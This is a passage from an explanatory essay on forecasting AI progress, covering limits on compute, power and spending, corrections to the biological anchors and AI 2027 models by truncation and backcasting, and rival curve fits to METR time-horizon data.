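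The forecaster's estimate of the ceiling may be badly wrong. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the slower trend reaches it 2.1 years later but the faster one only 11 months later, so the test works best against very fast trends.

A forecaster can sometimes show that a trend can't continue without estimating a fixed limit, by comparing the growth of a part with the growth of the whole. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At those rates, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing capacity roughly doubles each year. If that share were 5% now (an invented figure), it would reach 100% in a little over four years. Longer training runs would postpone that date, because they get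 more computation from the same chips.

### Two forecasts of unaffordable AI

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to follow OpenAI's compute trend. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which he guessed had cost $10 million. Compute use was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

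For the US government he set a ceiling of 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, because the Manhattan Project had cost about that share at its peak. The trend would reach it in 5 to 6 years. For private companies he used $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, which gave 3.5 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another 3 or 4 years, so he concluded that the trend could last ten years at most. (A footnote confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings the government's limit forward by four to six months.)

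In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used a far higher ceiling, all of US GDP. If the price of compute stayed the same, the cost of the largest model would pass US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would be November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, May 2027. Their ceiling was about a hundred times Carey's, but their dates were only about three years later.

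They also estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, and that by December 2025 a single model that followed the trend would need every chip in every data centre for three years. Even if there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, the date would move only to December 2026.

The trend broke long before it reached any of these limits. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, not billions, and it fell below OpenAI's line, which led Lohn and Musser to suspect that the slowdown had begun. Training compute grew about 3,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to Grok 4 in 2025, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, while OpenAI's trend would have required growth of more than a hundred million-fold. Carey had described his dates as upper bounds, and they were correct as upper bounds, but they did not help anyone predict when or why the trend would end.

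The CSET report's broader conclusion was less accurate. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but training compute then kept growing about 5-fold a year. They had good evidence that 11.5-fold annual growth could not continue, but that evidence had very little bearing on 5-fold growth.

### What a training run could use in 2030

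Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* applied the test to a slower trend in 2024. If training compute grew 4-fold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic), or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow. The last column below converts those sizes into dates, assuming 4-fold growth and leaving the 2030 supplies unchanged:

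| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 years before 2030 to 0.3 after |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 years before to 1.7 after |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 years before to 2.3 after |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.9 years before to 5.0 after |
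| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2.0 to 4.5 years after |

Epoch AI's power estimate shows how the method works. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts.

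US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity and might have 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW, slightly more than it would need. Epoch AI thought power would probably be the first limit reached.

Chip supply was a close second among the limits. A training run that stayed on the trend would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. One company might get only a fifth of the supply, so the world total would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI thought the main obstacles were chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

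The estimate for data is the least certain. The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), 30 times the largest known training set. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model and its data in proportion, so 30 times the data supports a model 30 times larger, which takes 900 times the compute to train. Images and video might roughly triple the supply of data. The range leaves out synthetic data, which AI models generate. Latency matters because training has to process many batches of data one after another, and each batch takes longer in a larger model.

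Epoch AI's later work mostly supports these conclusions. In a study with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. In another of its extrapolations, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 costs $200 billion and needs 2 million chips and 9 GW of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found continued growth feasible, and listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend.

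Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) is more pessimistic. Companies can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors are likely to expand in steps and wait for the returns on each, so longer building times slow the growth of compute. The post estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It includes the caveat that the effect could be smaller.

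### Spending and power in 2026

There is little sign of that slowdown so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when the post on lead times came out. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at 3-fold for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of US GDP. Lohn and Musser's middle projection had a single model costing as much as the entire US GDP that month.

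In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. If Bank of America's forecast of $1,163 billion for 2027 is right, growth will slow to about 60%. Even at that rate, spending would pass $10 trillion, a third of today's US GDP, around 2032, so this trend can't last far into the 2030s.

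The companies are already running short of their own cash. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. They can still borrow, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

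Power at single sites is growing faster than the 2024 report assumed. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace a site would reach 5 GW in 2028, whereas Epoch AI had given 5 GW as the top of its range for 2030. Builders might not keep up that pace, because new US transmission lines typically take about ten years.

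### Ceilings that were too low

Forecasters have often underestimated what companies would spend. In 2022, Lohn and Musser described a model that would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion, a price they called very high but affordable for a nation-state. Within about two years, Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of over 100,000 H100 chips, called Colossus, which it had built in 122 days. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. That is more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment, although Amazon's spending covers many projects.

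A ceiling on investment is also hard to set because it depends on how well AI works. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, as Epoch AI points out, so investors could reasonably spend trillions on AI that could do even a fraction of that work. A forecaster who extends a trend to advanced AI assumes that AI will become very valuable, so it would be inconsistent to cap investment at what today's products justify.

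*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives an example of how underestimating inputs can make a forecast date too late. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson put advanced AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The test is still useful despite these mistakes. Carey's ceiling for private companies may have been ten times too low, but on the trend he was testing, that error shifted the date of the limit by little more than a year. The same error would shift the date further at today's slower growth rates, so a forecaster should use a wide range of dates for the limit. Forecasters should also be more confident in physical limits than in financial ones, because power lines and chip factories take a long time to build even with more money.

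### Bending the curve

A limit justifies changing the forecast only from the date it binds, and it rarely justifies a flat cap, because the inputs keep growing. If AI companies' spending reached its largest possible share of the economy, it could still grow with the economy, by perhaps 3% a year, and computation per dollar has been doubling about every two years. Together these would increase compute by about 46% a year. Compute would then double just under a quarter as often as it does when it grows 5-fold a year.

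The difference can be large or nothing at all, depending on the milestone. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and assumes that horizons double every four months until a limit binds in January 2030:

| Growth after January 2030 | Horizon of one work-year | Horizon of ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | September 2029 | October 2030 |
| Half as fast | September 2029 | summer 2031 |
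| A quarter as fast | September 2029 | early 2033 |
| None | September 2029 | never |

The limit does not affect the first milestone. A forecaster who halved the growth rate from the start, because compute cannot grow forever, would put that milestone in 2033, more than three years too late if the rest of the forecast is right. The sharp bend in January 2030 is a simplification, since shortages usually build up gradually and investors may pull back before they reach a limit.

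*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* recommends extrapolating only to a time horizon of about one work-month, partly because of the possible bottlenecks around 2030 and partly because AI may speed up its own development. This cautious advice doesn't help a forecaster whose milestone is beyond that point.

### How much compute matters to time horizons

To choose the bend, a forecaster needs to know how much time horizons slow down when compute does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from a simple model. In it, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the long-run result is:

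growth rate of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here s is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute, λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, which implies that s was constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

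They checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single value of s fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But two families are not much evidence, and the largest models showed some sign of diminishing returns.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than on the simple trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they require happen after the slowdown. With diminishing returns, the delay for a 50% horizon of one week grows from two years to seven.

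This forecast started from a doubling time of seven months, and progress since then has made part of it out of date. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of a work-month. At four months per doubling, models would reach a work-month in about May 2027, before the projected slowdown starts, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. The argument still holds for more distant milestones.

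The most serious objection is that algorithms might keep improving after compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress is limited by experiments rather than by a shortage of researchers. Adding human researchers to their model changes little, because halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. AIs that do research could matter much more, since their numbers and abilities might grow very quickly. The AI Futures model allows for this, and in most of its simulations more than half of the progress towards advanced AI comes from software.

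Limits on training compute could greatly slow the growth of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. With training compute also growing 5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 17-fold. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would double 44% as often as before. If algorithmic progress depends on ever larger experiments, most of this remaining growth would fade too.

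Recent history somewhat supports the objection. According to Epoch AI, growth in new computing capacity fell from about 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, yet METR's time horizons began doubling faster. If the two growth rates were strictly proportional, time horizons would have begun doubling more slowly. However, chips from the 2023 surge took time to produce new models, and companies had just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the two trends could still move together over a longer period.

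## What if an extrapolation contradicts what has already happened?

A forecaster should remove the outcomes that the past has ruled out, then look for the assumption that produced them. Some forecasts give a sizeable probability that advanced AI arrived years ago. Others look reasonable for the future but give wrong values for the past when run backwards, a test called a backcast. In the best-known examples, most of the error came from one faulty input or formula, which forecasters could replace while keeping the rest of the model.

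### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, had to deal with probability assigned to dates that had already passed. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020, and then when someone will be able to afford that much computation.

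Nobody can measure the first quantity directly. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she gave weight to several answers, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
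| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network that computes as much as a brain, when feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, when feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, when feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
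| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to every anchor being far too low. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said the combined answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

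The anchors are rival hypotheses, and at most one is right. In a review of the report, Roodman suggested that the anchors should have to agree with each other. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* replied that this makes no sense for competing hypotheses. A forecaster should take a weighted average of the anchors and shift weight away from any anchor that the evidence counts against and toward the others.

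Only the lifetime anchor conflicted with the past. Its first estimate was about 10²⁷ FLOP, but the range was so wide that its lower end overlapped with training runs companies had already completed. One of these runs used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. The anchor therefore implied a substantial chance that an AI as important as the Industrial Revolution would need no more computation than AlphaStar.

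Cotra thought the estimate was far too low, and Epoch AI gives two reasons. Machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and if so little computation were enough for something so valuable, somebody would probably have done it already. Cotra raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight.

Only the second reason relies on the absence of transformative AI. It is weaker than it looks because it depends on someone having known how to use the computation. In 2020, few companies had tried to train a general AI at AlphaStar's scale, and an investor could not have bought a method for doing so.

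After Cotra added estimates of the supply of computation, her report gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

### Removing the levels already tried

When an extrapolation assigns probability to dates that have already passed, the standard correction is to truncate the distribution, which means deleting the part that evidence has ruled out and rescaling the rest to sum to one.

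In an invented example, the logarithm of the required compute follows a normal distribution with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 4, so the median requirement is 10^31 FLOP. Developers have already tried everything below 10^26.7 FLOP without success. The forecast gave those levels a probability of:

Φ((26.7 − 31) / 4) = Φ(−1.075) = 0.14

Truncation removes this 14% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.86. The new median is the 57th percentile of the original distribution, 10^31.7 FLOP, because the removed 14% and half of the remaining 86% lie below it.

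The forecaster could instead move the 14% to just above the present level, on the grounds that the low estimates were nearly right. The two methods give very different forecasts for the near future:

| | Original | Truncated | Moved to just above the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10^26.7 FLOP is enough | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that the next tenfold increase is enough | 6% | 7% | 20% |
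| 10th percentile | 10^25.9 | 10^28.0 | 10^26.7 |
| Median | 10^31.0 | 10^31.7 | 10^31.0 |
| 90th percentile | 10^36.1 | 10^36.5 | 10^36.1 |

If compute grows tenfold a year, the median wait is 5.0 years with truncation and 4.3 years with the other method. The methods differ more on the chance of success within a year, which is 7% with truncation and 20% with the other method. People who have to prepare for early arrival care most about that chance.

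Truncation is right when a developer with enough compute would have succeeded. Each failure then rules out a level without changing the relative odds of the higher levels. Moving the probability is right when the forecaster still trusts the reasons for the low estimate and thinks only something small is missing, such as a few months of engineering. Moving it needs separate evidence, because a forecaster who does so every year regardless of what happens will always predict a large chance of success in the next year.

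Real evidence is usually weaker than either method assumes, because a training run can fail even if it uses enough compute. The developer may have used poor methods or bad data. Companies may also have barely started to use the system, which matters when the milestone is an effect on the world, since factories and offices take years to reorganise. Let P be the probability below the present level and q the chance that an attempt with enough compute would still have failed. The probability that present compute is enough is then:

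P × q / (1 − P + P × q)

With P = 0.14 and q = 0.5, the result is 7.6%, and the median is about 10^31.4 FLOP. Setting q to zero gives full truncation. A careful forecaster would use a low q for small training runs, which thousands of teams have repeated with many designs, and a higher q for the largest runs, which one company may have finished a few months ago. The distribution then tapers off gradually below the present level.

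Truncation also shows how much of Cotra's discount the absence of transformative AI could justify. Suppose that the lifetime anchor had a median of 10^27 FLOP, a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude and a starting weight of 10%, and that everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP had failed to produce transformative AI. (The standard deviation and starting weight are invented.) Truncation removes 9% of the anchor, which raises its median to 10^27.3 FLOP and lowers its weight to 9.2%. Under these assumptions, most of the increase to 10^28 FLOP and most of any reduction in weight have to come from the argument that human designs are inefficient. With a wider distribution, the failures would explain more of both.

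The forecaster must also measure the requirement and the attempts in the same units. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, and the same number of operations now achieves more. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, cites an estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Over six years that is a factor of about 730, so a run of 10^26.7 FLOP today would be equivalent to about 10^29.6 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In the main example, truncating at 10^29.6 removes 36% of the distribution instead of 14%. This raises the median requirement to 10^32.9, but reduces the distance still to cover from 5.0 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

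By the same conversion, the largest training runs have passed the lifetime anchor's adjusted median of 10²⁸. If better algorithms have helped general abilities as much as they have helped the measured tasks, the absence of transformative AI is much stronger evidence against that anchor now than it was in 2020.

### Other ways to use the absence of advanced AI

Epoch AI's Direct Approach also takes into account that transformative AI has not arrived, but it starts from scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. The approach uses them to estimate how much compute a model would need to write long passages that a reader couldn't distinguish from a human's. A model could probably transform the economy without imitating people that well, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. The forecaster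 can then truncate the estimate in the same way as the anchors.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors*, from 2021, uses much less information about AI. In its simplest form, it treats each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt that failed. If f is the chance of success in the first year and n is the number of failed years since, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 / (1/f + n)

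With f = 1/100 and 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/170, or 0.6%. The chance over the next ten years is 5.6%, compared with 9.2% for the first ten years. Seventy years of failure reduce the forecast by less than half because a forecaster who thought success unlikely in any single year learns little from each failure.

What counts as an attempt matters more than the formula. Most of the compute ever used to train AI was used in the last few years. If each doubling of compute counts as an attempt, there were very few attempts in the 1970s and there may be many in the next decade. Counting years makes sense if progress depends mainly on someone having the right idea, while counting compute makes sense if it depends on scale, as AI progress since 2020 suggests.

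Forecasters can truncate a distribution of dates too. The biological anchors report gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. If 2030 arrives without it and nothing else has changed, the chance before 2050 becomes (47 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 42%. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 post, used this calculation to test her new forecast, which gave 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. If 2036 passed without transformative AI, she would have to give a 23% chance to the next four years, which the commenter thought was high. Such a result shows forecasters what their current forecast would commit them to believing later, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

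### Running *AI 2027* backwards

Truncation can't fix a model that gets the past wrong, because the error is in the formula or its inputs. titotal used a backcast to look for such errors in the *AI 2027* model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

For algorithms, the speed-up rose from 1.1 in 2025 to about 8.5 at the superhuman coder, following the formula:

speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

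Here x is the share of progress toward a superhuman coder that is complete. The model then averaged the result with 1, on the assumption that AI would not speed up the growth of compute. A negative x gives the speed-up at an earlier date. When titotal ran the calculation back to 2022, the combined factor was about 0.6.

titotal concluded that, according to the formula, research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. (A factor of exactly 0.6 would make it 83%.) But Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. To get a factor of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the same formula, the speed-up at the arrival of a superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, which is almost no speed-up at all.

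The forecasters replied that the factor should not be extended below 1, because it compares the speed of research with and without help from AI. A factor of 0.6 would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down by 40%. titotal had anticipated this objection and argued that nothing special happened in 2025, so someone who started the same simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds.

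Both points are reasonable, but refusing to run the formula backwards would not have fixed it. The trouble came from the bug described earlier. The corrected version applies the formula to the speed-up minus 1:

speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

| x | Original speed-up | Corrected speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 (2025) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
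| 1 (superhuman coder) | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The corrected factor approaches 1 further back in time and never falls below it, so it passes the backcast without a special rule. The same mistake had produced the impossible values for 2022 and made the forecast too early.

A backcast of the time horizons themselves is harder to interpret. titotal gives GPT-3, a model from 2020, an 80% horizon of 2 seconds, and *AI 2027* started from 15 minutes in early 2025. The difference is 8.8 doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, they take 40 months, so the exponential curve puts GPT-3's horizon in late 2021, more than a year too late. On the superexponential curve, the earlier doublings took longer. They add up to 69 months, which puts GPT-3's horizon in the spring of 2019, about a year too early. (These dates leave out the speed-up from AI, which is small in the corrected version.)

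The exponential curve's miss is no reason to reject it if the forecaster believes that growth sped up in 2024 and uses the 4.5-month doubling time only for the years since. A backcast tests only what a model implies about the past. But the forecaster then has to explain why growth changed and why it won't change again. The superexponential curve's miss is harder to excuse, because a single rule is supposed to cover both early and late doublings. Still, a one-year miss over almost six years is modest, given how hard it is to measure a two-second horizon precisely.

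Forecasters also have to choose how far back to test. A chart on the *AI 2027* website left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look better. The project explained that these models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal was not convinced, because the chart included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was only 8 seconds. A forecaster should decide how far back the relevant data go before seeing how well the curve fits them, even though tasks lasting a few seconds may have little to do with software projects.

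### Replacing a part or rejecting the whole

Astral Codex Ten uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions of Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and a later model by Davidson against Epoch AI's data on what happened afterwards. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation. Their big error was on algorithms, which they assumed would improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

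Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3 years for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not do so for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the old image classifier was an easy task.

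The effect of this one input is easy to calculate. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth rates from 2020:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Time for twelve orders of magnitude | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

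Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put in the newer numbers. Correcting the anchors would have changed the result far less. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems have already passed the shortest horizon without becoming transformative, and that the longest horizon is probably unnecessary. It adds that the errors at the two ends roughly cancel out.

Changing the inputs can also move the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's compute requirements but takes other inputs from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), which moves the median to about 2090. Forecasters who used the same framework and anchors could therefore disagree by half a century, so a missed date is weak evidence against the framework or the anchors.

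Replacing one part of the model is reasonable here because the faulty input was separate from the others, its author had marked it as uncertain, and the new value comes from measurements of algorithms, not from a search for a number that gives the desired date. If forecasters could choose values that way, they could rescue any model after each failure. The corrected model describes the growth of effective compute from 2020 to 2025, but its estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs remains untested. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters, which is not independent evidence.

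The original report's range was also too narrow, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more probability, even before anyone knew the right value.

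The *AI 2027* model needed larger changes. Besides fixing the formula, the AI Futures Project rebuilt how it modeled AI speeding up research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the project's median for full coding automation became about 3 to 5 years later, mostly because of this work and less because of new evidence about AI. The project kept the basic method of extrapolating time horizons, which the backcast of the speed-up factor had not tested.

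A forecaster should reject the whole model when no plausible inputs reproduce the past, or when the mechanism that drives it has stopped. Better constants could not have fixed the 1960 population formula once richer societies began having fewer children. Roodman's growth model has a milder form of this problem, because it errs in the same direction for long periods and so needs a different equation.

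A predicted date that passes without the event is a weaker reason to reject an extrapolation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same basic approach and predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the method's record as surprisingly good. A forecaster who had rejected the method because of Moravec's first date would also have rejected what now look like some of the better long-range forecasts, although nobody can score them until human-level AI arrives.

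Some frameworks are so flexible that past events can't contradict them. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her report, praises her framework for assuming almost nothing, since someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can enter a higher compute requirement. That makes the framework useful for organising a disagreement. It also means that a backcast can test only a particular set of inputs, so forecasters should record their inputs in advance and test those.

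## How much does the forecast change when an extreme curve is dropped or given less weight?

Dropping an extreme curve or giving it less weight often moves a forecast's median by only a year or two, but it can move the far end of the range by more than a decade. The effect is larger when the curve had a lot of weight or the milestone is far off. Forecasters have to set the weights mostly by argument, because very different curves fit the measurements of AI progress about equally well.

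### Four curves through the same data

A February 2026 re-analysis of METR's time horizons, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested how much the data say about the shape of the trend. It uses item response theory, which here estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of AI models together:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (AI model's ability − task's difficulty)

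Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong AI models from weak ones. A task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people, plus a random amount for each task. The random amount is included because METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty even when they take people equally long. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long.

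The re-analysis then assumes that an AI model's ability depends on its release date, with some random scatter, and tries four trends:

- Linear: ability rises at a steady rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially.
- Quadratic: ability rises faster and faster, so the horizon grows superexponentially, though it never reaches infinity at a finite date.
- Power law: ability can speed up or slow down, depending on the exponent. The data favour speeding up.
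- Saturating: ability follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at a ceiling.

All four fit almost equally well. Their main predictive scores, which add up how much probability each curve gave to results left out of the fit, differ by at most about 6 points. The dates they give for a 50% horizon are much further apart:

| Trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
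| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A horizon of 125 years is a very demanding estimate of what the Automated Coder needs. The three rising curves reach a one-month horizon within 10 months of each other, but their dates for a 125-year horizon are spread over 31 months. The linear curve alone gives less than a 2.5% chance of an Automated Coder before June 2031, which is a year and a half after the quadratic curve's average date. The saturating curve is extreme in the other direction, because it levels off permanently before AI can do a month-long task.

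The dates seem to be based on a month of about 730 hours, which is every hour in a calendar month, instead of METR's 167 working hours. The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so using working hours would make its dates about nine months earlier.

The re-analysis also reports that an AI model's 80% horizon depends on how it is defined. It can be the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length, or on tasks of that length picked at random. In the re-analysis, the second horizon is about a tenth as long as the first, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, got much longer 80% horizons from a similar statistical model. He suspects that the differences in difficulty found in the re-analysis are really errors in the estimated task lengths. Switching from the first definition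 to the second delays the forecast date of a 125-year horizon by 10 months on the quadratic curve and 20 on the linear one, which is less than the 34 to 44 months between the two curves.

### METR's case for an exponential

In METR's original comparison, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is good evidence against those two curves, but it doesn't rule out a milder superexponential curve such as the quadratic, and METR made the comparison before most of the recent speed-up. METR's Thomas Kwa suggested adding the older AI models to the re-analysis, which he expected to favour an exponential or a slightly superexponential power law. With those models included, the scores of the four curves differed by only about 3 points. The older data showed a bend that none of the smooth curves followed well.

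Korenblit, a data science student, fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, which the fit placed in early 2024. Stacking, a method that weights curves so that their mixture best predicts left-out data, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and a single straight line 36%. Korenblit considers this a slight preference for the bent line rather than a clear result.

METR doesn't fit a saturating curve either, partly because the estimated ceiling is so unstable, as an invented example shows. Three S-curves and an exponential all pass through 12 hours today, and the early growth of each has a doubling time of four months:

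| Ceiling | A year ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.7 hours | 12 hours | 52 hours | 90 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 89 hours | 437 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 95 hours | 714 hours |
| None (exponential) | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |

A year ago the lowest and highest curves were only 12% apart. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so fitting the curves to the data could not have distinguished them. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. A forecaster who leaves out the saturating curve because its ceiling is hard to estimate is in effect assuming that the ceiling is too high to matter.

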